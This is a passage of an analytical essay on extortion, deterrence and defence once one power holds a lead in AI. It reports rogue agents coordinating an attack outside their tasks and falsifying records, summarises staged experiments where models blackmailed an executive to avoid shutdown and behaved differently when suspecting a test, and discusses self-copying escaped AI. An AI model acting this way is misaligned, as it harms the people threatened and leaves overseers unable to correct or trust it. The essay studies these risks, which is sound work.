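The agents divided the work among themselves. One coordinator handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients passed parts of them on. Other agents recruited those near the end of their budgets to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own chances but would inform the rest. Of 533 agents that were exchanging messages before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks. About 7 per cent of the agents in METR's sample falsified parts of their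 own records, always in small trials.

Rogue agents this organised might be able to carry out a threat, and perhaps also to call one off, which many terrorist leaders cannot do. But the agents' cooperation sometimes broke down in conflicts. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack slowed when many of their runs ended.

METR's investigators focused on one week and had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. They did not examine whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. One investigator, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

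### Blackmail in staged scenarios

Models have attempted extortion in experiments. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave each of 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. Emails in the account showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

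The scenario made blackmail the obvious move. Anthropic acknowledged that it had placed the crucial facts close together and left the model few other options. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compared research on scheming AI with 1970s claims, based on anecdotes and made without proper controls, that apes had learned language.

The models may also have been playing a part in a story. To test this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it thought the scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model blackmailed because it recognised the scenario as fictional, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

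In 2026 Anthropic reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had ever resorted to blackmail in this test. Training may have removed the tendency, or the models may recognise the test because it is famous. Researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few weeks before Haiku 4.5, misbehaved somewhat more when they suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test.

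The models in these experiments needed only a secret and an email account to make a threat. Such a threat would not sway a whole government, but it might sway the official who decides how to answer a ransom demand. A rogue agent could threaten the public with a cyberattack and that official with exposure at the same time.

### Deterring a rogue AI

Generous and colleagues doubt that threats would work against a powerful rogue AI. Deterrence requires an opponent that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives, and that sanctions, legal penalties and even bombs may lose their effect once it can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. They recommend monitoring for rogue AI, keeping detection methods out of training data, and preparing response teams.

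This argument conflates whether the AI has anything to lose with whether anyone can take it away. Generous and colleagues describe the AI as self-preserving, so it would presumably care about being destroyed. The difficulty is finding every copy. If the dominant power had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten copies, independently of the others, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of finding them all.

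An AI with goals beyond survival could also lose its chance to achieve them. It might need chips, money or people's cooperation, and a power could cut off its access to these without finding every copy of it, much as a state can set back a terrorist group's cause without catching every member. I think "cannot be deterred" is therefore too strong, at least for an AI whose plans depend on the outside world.

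Other writers propose offering AI systems incentives to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems with the right to own property and make contracts would have more to gain from continuing trade than from conflict. *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, suggests paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves or work honestly while they are still too weak to take over. An AI with a 2 per cent chance of getting everything it wants by escaping should prefer a guaranteed payment worth 5 per cent of that, unless it is risk-seeking.

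The AI also has to believe that it will receive what it was promised. A company can feed its model false information, so the model may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. An escaped AI could verify more independently but would have less to offer, because it could not prove that it had deleted every copy of itself. Deals therefore look more promising before an escape than after one. After an escape, the dominant power could still reward restraint in stages, for example with access to a limited number of chips, and stop if the AI broke the agreement.

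If neither threats nor deals work, the power has to remove the AI by force. Michael Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three drastic ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world: nuclear explosions high above the Earth to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or crowd it out. Vermeer doubts that any would be effective, and the first two would greatly harm people who depend on the same machines as the AI.

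That shared dependence gives a widespread rogue AI some of the protection that a kidnapper gets from standing among hostages. Attacking the AI would cause damage even if it had threatened no one. If it made a modest demand, the power would have to weigh the losses from giving in against both the harm the AI threatened and the damage from removing it.

### Leverage over a stronger AI

The dominant power could itself be an AI, far more capable than the older systems still running on private servers. If it were indifferent to people, the older systems could not extort it by threatening cities. They would have to threaten its chips or electricity, which it would guard more closely than any government guards all its cities.

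The stronger AI would also know its opponents unusually well. A government has to guess how a terrorist leader will respond to a refusal. An AI threatened by a known open-weight model could download the same weights and test how a thousand copies respond when their demands are refused. If five copies carried out the threat, the estimated risk would be 0.5 per cent, well below the critical 3 per cent, and the stronger AI could refuse with some confidence. The estimate would be worthless if the threatener had secretly altered its weights, and unreliable if the copies behaved differently when they suspected a test, as Claude Opus 4 did.

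The same procedure could help a threatener make its threat credible. An older system could train itself never to back down, publish its new weights, and invite the stronger AI to test them. The stronger AI would still have to confirm that the system controlling the weapon was running those weights.

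## Whether a superintelligent defender could block the attack

A power that could stop the attack could refuse the demand and let the forty people try, without knowing whether the threatener was bluffing. A superintelligent defender's ability to block an attack differs greatly between computer viruses and biological ones, partly because a software fix doesn't have to be manufactured.

### One attack and a thousand

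In the earlier example, the power expected to lose 50 by refusing, because it saw a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 in an attack. If its defences stop nine attacks in ten, the expected loss falls to 5, and it refuses a demand for 30. The critical risk rises from 3 per cent to 30 per cent, so only a threatener who seemed quite likely to attack could still succeed. If the defences stop more than 97 per cent of attacks, the power would lose less than 30 on average even if an attack were certain, so it should refuse no matter how serious the threatener appears.

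But attackers can keep trying. If the defences stop 99.9 per cent of attacks, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For 1,000 attempts this is about 63 per cent. A defence that stops 99.99 per cent brings it down to about 10 per cent.

| Share of attacks stopped | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
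|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The effect on extortion depends on who makes the attempts. If a thousand groups have one try each against the 99.9 per cent defence, none of them has much leverage, because the expected loss from each attack is only 1. The power can rightly refuse every demand and still probably suffer a catastrophe. If one threatener can make all thousand attempts, and a single success does the full damage, the expected loss from its campaign is about 630, which brings the critical risk back below 5 per cent. The same quality of defence therefore protects less against an AI agent that can attack computers repeatedly than against a group with two vials.

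Real attempts are seldom independent. If a thousand groups copy the same method, a defence either stops all of them or lets all of them through. Catastrophe is then less likely than if the attempts were independent, but larger if it happens.

The power also has to know how good its defences are. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one attack in a thousand would succeed, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials with no failures. An AI could run that many in simulation, but they would cover only the attack methods it had thought of.

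### When more effort on both sides favours defence

AI helps attackers as well as defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes when both sides invest more. In its example, a country builds a wall along half its border, which does little good because the attacker can go round it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the attacker is worse off than before. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and German forces used the gap in 1940.

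Their model of software works in a similar way. A system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N.

With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
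| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 700 | 210 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

More effort helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. After that it helps the defender.

The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might when they use similar AI tools, the defender does better. But the model also assumes that repairs take no time, so a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it.

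The same pattern should appear wherever a defender can make each point safe and has the resources to cover every point, while an attacker can exploit any gap that remains. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks to future work.

A dominant power could also invest far more than its opponents. If it found 900 of the 1,000 flaws and the attacker found 90, the attacker would be left with about nine that the defender had missed. If they found 990 and 99, the attacker would be left with about one, which might be enough for an attack.

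History offers a little reassurance about new technology. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) relies partly on a graph of deaths in conflict that has no obvious long-run trend. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that such deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons illustrate his point, because they have made it much easier to destroy a city but no one has used them in war since 1945.

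### What a lead in AI could buy

The optimistic case is that a power with far better AI could find software flaws before attackers do, design vaccines within hours, and invent sensors and interceptors that nobody else could build. It would be rich enough to deploy these defences. By the time weaker actors had AI good enough to make a weapon, the defence against it would already be in place. If the lead were long enough, the power could block every kind of attack.

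Pessimists reply that research is only part of defence. Somebody has to make the doses and fit the air filters, which takes time however good the designs are. The defender also has to protect whole populations, while the attacker chooses when and where to strike and may need to succeed only once.

### Software

The optimistic case is strongest in software. A fix can be copied with almost no effort, and AI is already good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Defenders can also remove code that attackers might reach, which lowers the total number of flaws in the model. Constantin's *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (2026) describes such work on 25 open-source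 projects.

The results for 2026 are less encouraging for defenders. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws by 13 November. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searches. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so defenders have about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with.

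Google uses a much narrower count. It found 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The monthly rate rose by about two thirds, mainly because attackers quickly exploited flaws that were already public. In one case, a group of attackers struck within four days of the flaw's announcement, and five more groups followed within the week.

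Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Google's researchers think AI may be making this comparison easier. Anyone who has not yet installed the fix is in more danger than before it was published. The rating agency Moody's reported in October that organisations typically take three months to patch an exploited flaw.

Repairs also lag behind discoveries. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic has been using its strongest models to search open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard. On 2 November they stood as follows:

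| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic's detailed public ledger lists even fewer fixes, with 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more as reported, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but marked only 15 more as fixed. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19. However, KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that partners such as Microsoft repair their own software quietly, so those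 fixes never appear in the ledger.

Anthropic blames the delay on the limited number of people who can check reports and write and distribute fixes. A superintelligent defender could do most of that work itself, so this delay may not last. Getting fixes installed is harder, because a hospital can't always restart its equipment when a fix arrives, and some power stations run old programs that nobody maintains.

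In late 2021, a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a great many programs, tested how fast defenders could move. Alibaba's cloud security team privately reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. It became public on 9 December, and attackers quickly began to use it. The government of Quebec took nearly 4,000 websites offline as a precaution. In January 2022 the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had seen no significant intrusions through the flaw, but warned that attackers might be waiting to use access they had already gained. Defenders seem to have avoided the worst damage, though doing so meant taking some services offline.

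Attackers have not yet made much use of the flaws that AI finds. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they had exploited about 1 per cent of these flaws by July. VulnCheck knew of only two attacks on the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic. These figures cover only reported flaws, so they can't include any that an attacker has found and kept secret.

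Secret flaws are a poor basis for extortion, however, because a superintelligent defender might fix one within minutes of seeing it demonstrated. An attacker's hoard of flaws should also lose value over time. Anthropic marked more than 1,600 of its own findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck warns that the longer a finding sits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. An attacker that has already used its flaws to plant hidden code in thousands of systems is more dangerous, because fixing the flaws would not remove the code.

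### Pathogens

Against pathogens, the defender's intelligence helps most with designing a vaccine, which is already quick. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of a coronavirus vaccine about two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome, so an AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved about two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months after the design was settled.

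AI could save some of the remaining time by predicting which designs are safe, planning trials and running factories better. In an emergency, a government could also accept more risk and start vaccinating earlier. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a new vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days. But people would still need weeks to develop immunity, and factories would still have to fill billions of vials.

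An epidemic can spread widely even if the 100-day goal is met. If the number of infected people doubles every three days, 100 cases become a million in 40 days. At that rate, detecting the outbreak at 1,000 cases instead of 100,000 gives the defender about 20 more days. AI could help by searching the genetic material in sewage or air samples for unfamiliar sequences, although someone has to collect the samples first.

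The best early defences work against any airborne germ, even one that nobody has identified. They include well-fitting masks, filters, and lamps that disinfect air with ultraviolet light. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested one type of lamp, far-UVC, in a room-sized chamber and reduced airborne bacteria by 98 per cent.

These defences don't have to be perfect, because an epidemic dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect three others, the defender has to prevent more than two thirds of infections. Masks that prevent half and clean air that prevents half of the rest would bring the average down from 3 to 0.75. If each would normally infect ten others, the disease would be much harder to stop, since the defender would have to prevent more than 90 per cent of infections. The pessimistic argument that one success is enough applies less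 to a society with clean air and good masks, because a release there wouldn't necessarily become a catastrophe.

Unlike a silent attacker, an extortionist also gives warning. The forty people have allowed the country a week, which it could use to distribute masks, close schools and test travellers. It could not manufacture hundreds of millions of masks in that time, let alone fit lamps in every office. A power that had spent the previous five years making masks and fitting lamps could refuse the demand with far more confidence than one that had spent them designing better vaccines.

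A superintelligent defender might or might not be able to block a pathogen attack, and once a demand has arrived, earlier preparation matters more than intelligence. The dominant power might have protected its own citizens well but not people elsewhere. If it cared about those people, the extorting group could threaten a city in a poorer country.

### Mirror life

Some biological threats might leave no good defence after release. Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the natural enemies of bacteria might be unable to attack them. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence of safety emerged, and thought that creating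 them was probably at least a decade away. AI that speeds up biology could shorten that time for both defenders and attackers.

A superintelligent defender could design drugs for people and perhaps for livestock, and some existing antibiotics might work. But nobody can protect a whole forest this way or treat every insect that pollinates crops. If the bacteria spread through soil and wild animals, the defender would be trying to protect a few indoor places while the natural world outside collapsed. This is the clearest case for pessimism, and the only dependable defence is to keep anyone from making the bacteria.

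A government that could not get nuclear weapons might want mirror life as a doomsday deterrent, to be released if an enemy overthrew it. Such a threat would have an extremely low critical risk. If the damage were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a power would do better to meet a demand for 30 at any risk above 0.003 per cent. But the bacteria would also kill the government's own people, including its leaders and their children, so hardly anyone would believe a threat to release them over a modest demand. The threat is more believable from a regime about to fall, as with nuclear weapons, or from a rogue AI that can't catch a disease and no longer needs people.

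Mirror bacteria could also leak by accident, like the contents of the group's badly sealed vials. Since a leak would harm the owner too, a dominant power might be able to persuade the owner to accept another form of protection instead.

### Drones and missiles

Attacks by drones and missiles are easier to survive because the weapons don't multiply. Each one that gets through does limited damage, so stopping 99 per cent of a thousand small drones prevents nearly all of the harm. The same interception rate would fail against a thousand nuclear warheads, because ten would still get through.

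Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model of missiles fired at a warship. If an attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors spread evenly among them, and each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its missile, then the expected number that get past the interceptors is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If each interceptor hits 80 per cent of the time and the ship fires two at every missile, four out of 100 missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 40 get through, so growth on both sides favours the attacker. The defender can't make a wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

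A dominant power could avoid this result by firing more interceptors at each missile. Firing four at each missile reduces the expected share that gets through from four in 100 to about one in 600. Better AI could also make each interceptor more accurate. Against a poor state with a few dozen ordinary missiles, the power could probably afford both.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do what interceptors can't, because a swarm can hover around a target, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers in turn. A defender with enough drones might fill the airspace, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain. Until the defender has that many, larger swarms would probably help attackers.

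The power would also need defensive drones wherever an attack could begin. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, including one base more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and damaged or destroyed several bombers. Russia's air defences along the front were of little use against drones launched near their targets.

AI could design the defensive drones quickly, but factories would have to build them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and suggests that slow progress in robotics may delay turning an AI lead into military dominance. The optimistic case here depends on automated factories. A power that had them could protect its most important sites well, though probably not every market and railway station.

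### Nuclear arsenals

A nuclear state can deter an attack only if some of its weapons, known as a second-strike force, would survive and reach their targets. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI could endanger this force in at least two ways. AI-based intelligence might find warheads, land-based missiles and submarines far more easily than people can, and autonomous weapons might destroy command systems, or the nuclear weapons themselves, very quickly.

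Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear arsenals harder to protect. But past efforts to find mobile missiles have gone badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition made about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and related sites, and investigators later could not confirm that it had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

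Much of that problem lay in searching a large area quickly and telling real launchers from decoys, and AI should be very good at both. It should be less good at finding submarines, because sea water blocks or weakens most signals, and even a superintelligence cannot analyse a signal that its sensors never receive. Few weak states have submarines quiet enough to take advantage of this. North Korea relies mostly on missiles that it moves by road and rail and hides in tunnels.

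The power would still have to stop almost every warhead. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 warheads before launch, independently of the others, it would have a 61 per cent chance of destroying them all. If its missile defences also stopped 90 per cent of any surviving warheads, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that at least one landed.

In the earlier example, the power would gain 30 by overthrowing the regime, and had to hold back if it saw more than a 3 per cent chance of losing 1,000. If one warhead hitting a city would be a loss that large, a 5 per cent chance of it is enough to deter the power, even though its defence seems almost perfect. Raising the defence's success rate against each warhead from 99 to 99.5 per cent reduces the chance to 2.5 per cent, and attacking becomes the better choice.

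No government could measure its own abilities that precisely, because the only full test would be the war. One undiscovered tunnel might hold ten warheads. The weak state would also have its own AI to design decoys and plan movements. It might keep a warhead abroad, where neither the first strike nor the missile defences would affect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the best AI gives its owner dominance over a rival only slightly behind, and think the AI might need to be many steps ahead.

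Nuclear arsenals therefore fit the pessimistic case unless the lead is very large. A failed defence against them could also be worse than none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that nuclear states which fear losing their weapons would have to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously, and would move closer to launching at short notice. Citing a 2018 paper by Geist and Lohn, they add that the mere impression that a rival could eliminate those weapons might be enough to cause this. The dominant power might reduce the damage it would suffer in an attack but make an attack more likely.

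### Threateners choose the weapon

The dominant power has to defend itself in every domain, because a threatener needs only one that works. A government that secures its software may next be threatened with a pathogen. But most threateners can't switch easily. A criminal gang that is good at breaking into computers doesn't know how to grow viruses, and neither it nor the forty people could assemble a nuclear arsenal. If the power blocked software attacks and made epidemics containable, it would still face nuclear states and perhaps a few makers of mirror life, but it could refuse the demands of most other threateners.

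The period before it reached that position would be dangerous. An AI might design most of the defences soon after the power took the lead, but installing them could take years, and threateners could see the work happening. A group that expected every building to have clean air within five years would have a reason to make its demand before then.

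## Refusing to pay: reputation, resources and the record

Until its defences are ready, the dominant power has to decide how to answer demands. In the earlier example, it loses 30 by paying and 50 on average by refusing, because it sees a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 if it refuses. Paying is better if nobody ever threatens it again. But suppose that refusing would discourage all later threateners, while paying would bring an average of m further demands of the same size in total. If the power paid those too, it would lose an average of 30(1 + m). This is more than 50 if m exceeds two thirds, so refusing can be better even when paying would bring fewer than one further demand on average.

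If the power also pays the later demands, and each of those payments attracts more, an average of 0.4 further demands per payment is enough, as it was when a single group made repeated demands.

Governments often argue for never paying on the grounds that refusal deters later threats. This assumes that later threateners learn something from a refusal, a claim that game theorists found surprisingly hard to justify.

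### The chain-store paradox

In the 1970s the economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can either share the market or start a price war, which costs both of them money. Fighting the first rival to frighten off the rest seems sensible.

Selten showed that this reasoning fails if everyone is rational and knows the chain's costs. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it shares the market. The last rival will therefore enter whatever happened earlier, and a price war in the second-to-last town would deter no one. The rival in that town knows this, so it enters too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival enters and the chain never fights, however many towns there are.

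A dominant power that faces ten threateners in turn is in the same position as the chain. If they all know that it would rather pay than refuse, they know it will pay the tenth. Refusing the ninth would therefore not deter the tenth, so the power will pay the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier threatener, back to the first, the forty people with the pathogen.

### How a small doubt restores deterrence

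Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having challengers think there is a small chance, p, that the defender always fights, perhaps because it enjoys fighting. A challenger gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the defender gives in, and b − 1 if it enters and the defender fights, where b is between 0 and 1. It therefore stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is greater than b.

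Even a defender that would rather give in has a reason to fight, because fighting makes it look like the stubborn kind that always fights, while giving in even once proves that it is not. When only one challenger is left, only a stubborn defender will fight, so p has to exceed b to deter that challenger.

With two left, let f be the total chance of a fight from either kind of defender. A fight raises the last challenger's belief from p to p/f. A defender that is only pretending to be stubborn fights just often enough to raise this belief to b, where the last challenger is undecided, so f = p/b. The current challenger stays out if f is greater than b, which means that p must exceed b². Repeating the argument for n remaining challengers gives

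p > bⁿ.

If b is 0.5 and ten threateners remain, the belief only has to exceed 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent, so the first will make no threat even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the power is pretending.

The threatener in the earlier example is bolder than that. It gains 30 if the power pays. If the power refuses, the threatener has a 5 per cent chance of carrying out the threat and losing 200, which is an average loss of 10. So b is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75.

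| Challengers left | Belief needed if b = 0.5 | Belief needed if b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 25 | 0.000003% | 0.08% |

Reputation works best early in a long series of challenges. If b is 0.5 and challengers see a 10 per cent chance that the defender is stubborn, they stay out until only three of them are left, then begin to test the defender. A dominant power may be partly protected from this late testing because nobody knows how many threateners are still to come.

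Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with observing that a reputation can survive even when every challenger knows the defender is pretending, as long as none is sure that the others know. An AI system built to refuse might create much more than a small doubt if outsiders could check how it was built.

Threateners can have reputations too. In a second version of the game, a single challenger returns repeatedly, and the defender suspects that it might gain from challenging even if the defender always fights. Each side then accepts losses in the hope that the other will give in first. Each is likely to hold out in any one round, but a side that is only pretending to gain from fighting eventually gives in. The American contest with Iran over the Strait of Hormuz resembles this version more than the one with a row of towns. A challenger that really gains from a fight, such as a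 cult that wants mass death, will not be put off by the defender's reputation.

### When conceding preserves strength

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the defender can fight as often as it likes. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman asks what happens if each fight leaves the defender weaker. His model has a central power and two challengers, and each challenger decides whether to resist or hand over something the central power wants.

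Suppose the stake in each dispute is 30 and a fight costs 20. A strong power that fights the first challenger wins 30 and is 10 better off. But if that fight reduces what it could win from the second challenger from 30 to 15, a second fight is no longer worth 20. The second challenger can see this and resists, so the power ends up with 10 in total. If the power instead lets the first challenger keep the 30, it is still strong enough to fight the second. If the second challenger thinks the power is at least 60 per cent likely to be strong, it hands over 30, and the power ends up with 30 instead of 10.

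A weak power can concede without revealing its weakness, because strong powers also concede in this situation. Treisman makes an exception for a challenger that wants to destroy the power in a single round. A demand that the dominant power switch off its defences could fall under this exception.

Treisman illustrates the model with two empires. Between 1895 and 1902 Britain gave way to the United States over a border in South America, the right to build a canal in Central America and the Alaskan frontier. France and Russia were more dangerous rivals, and for part of this time Britain was fighting the Boer War, which took up to 300,000 troops. The concessions do not seem to have made Britain look weak to France, which backed down when Britain mobilised its navy after French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898.

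Spain under Philip IV fought almost everyone to keep up its reputation. A campaign in Italy helped cut funding for its forces in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch were not intimidated. They captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630.

Treisman says that these cases do not test his theory, and a critic could pick others. But they support his point that observers take account of circumstances. If fighting would have been very damaging, a concession reveals little, since even a resolute state would have made it. Treisman suggests that American concessions to a nuclear-armed North Korea would not show that Washington was afraid of countries without nuclear weapons. Paying the forty people need not make a dominant power look soft to a gang of computer criminals, but it would still lead every other group with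 a pathogen to expect payment.

### Whether abundant AI removes the limit

Lord Rosebery warned in 1895 that without strict limits on intervention, Britain "should always be simultaneously engaged in some forty wars". A power with abundant AI might be able to fight that many at once, at least if software did the fighting. It could run a thousand copies of its best AI investigator to pursue a thousand gangs in parallel, and pursuing one gang would hardly reduce its capacity to pursue the next.

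The argument for conceding holds only if fighting weakens the central power. Treisman notes that a power that loses little by fighting can fight many times without losing credibility. In the example above, a second fight stops being worthwhile only if the first reduces what the power could win from it by more than a third.

AI does less to replenish supplies that take time to make. If the power refused the first group and then had to send all its masks and vaccine to one city, a second group could see that the warehouses were empty. Voters' patience with casualties may also run out. I expect abundance to remove most of the limit for cyberattacks and investigations, but not for pathogens or missiles until automated factories can restock quickly.

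Fighting might even make an AI power stronger, for instance if it improved its defences after every attack. Such a power would have no reason to save its strength by conceding, and might be on its way to becoming a singleton. Treisman observes that if winning a war usually strengthened the winner, the world would by now consist of a single state.

### Governments and kidnappers

The United States and Britain have long said they will not make concessions to terrorists who take hostages. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the American policy to March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. President Nixon said at a press conference that his government would not give in to blackmail. Within hours the kidnappers murdered two Americans and a Belgian.

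In the 1970s, Jenkins worked on RAND's first studies of the question, which compared hostage cases in several countries. Brazil met every demand, freeing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay and Argentina's government refused, but companies in Argentina paid huge ransoms. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. The researchers concluded that destroying the kidnapping groups, often by brutal means, had mattered more than any policy on concessions.

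The best evidence for refusing comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). They compared kidnappings of citizens from three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay. Using a statistical model that allowed the underlying rate of kidnapping to shift at unknown dates, they estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation led to between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013 the range was 26 to 57 per cent.

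These groups differed less in practice than in their declared policies. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases involving Americans from 2001 to 2013, compared with 23.8 per cent for the ten paying countries. From 1978 to 2000, the American figure was 23.1 per cent, slightly higher than that of the paying countries. The study therefore compares countries that concede more often with those that concede less often.

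Two other studies that Jenkins reviews found no sign that kidnappers choose victims from countries that pay. One came from the military academy at West Point in 2015, and the other, from the think tank New America in 2017, covered 1,185 Western hostages. Many kidnappers take whoever is within reach. These results and the earlier finding could both be right if ransoms fund more kidnappings of people from all countries. Each country that pays would then suffer only part of the harm its payment causes, whereas a dominant power, as the most tempting target, would probably suffer much of it.

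Hostages fare worse when their governments refuse to pay. In the West Point study, jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of those from other Western countries. New America found that such groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans. Jenkins cautions that the groups' hatred of the United States may explain part of the difference.

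Because some deals are secret, researchers who count only known concessions will overestimate how often governments refuse. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, against its own policy, to free hostages in Lebanon. In 1985 Israel freed 700 prisoners after hijackers released the last passengers of an American airliner, but it denied that the two releases were connected.

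Secrecy also affects what threateners believe. In the chain-store game, every challenger sees how the defender treated earlier ones. A power that pays in secret may hope to keep its reputation, but once people know it sometimes pays secretly, its public refusals are less convincing. Jenkins reports that even when commandos rescued hostages, some terrorists believed the rescue was a cover story for a ransom.

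A government that refuses to pay may shift the threat to others. Argentina's guerrillas switched their targets from officials to company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Extortionists who expect the dominant power to refuse could likewise target its companies, or a poorer ally that lacks the resources to hold out.

### Ransomware

Far more data exist on ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files before demanding money to unlock them. Many gangs now steal the data and threaten to publish it, with or without locking the files. The share of victims who pay has fallen steeply. Coveware, a firm that negotiates for victims, put it at a peak of about 85 per cent in 2019 (Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*) and at 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 (TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*). In the second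 quarter of 2026 the rate reached another record low, and only 15 per cent of victims paid when the criminals had stolen data without locking anything (Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026)).

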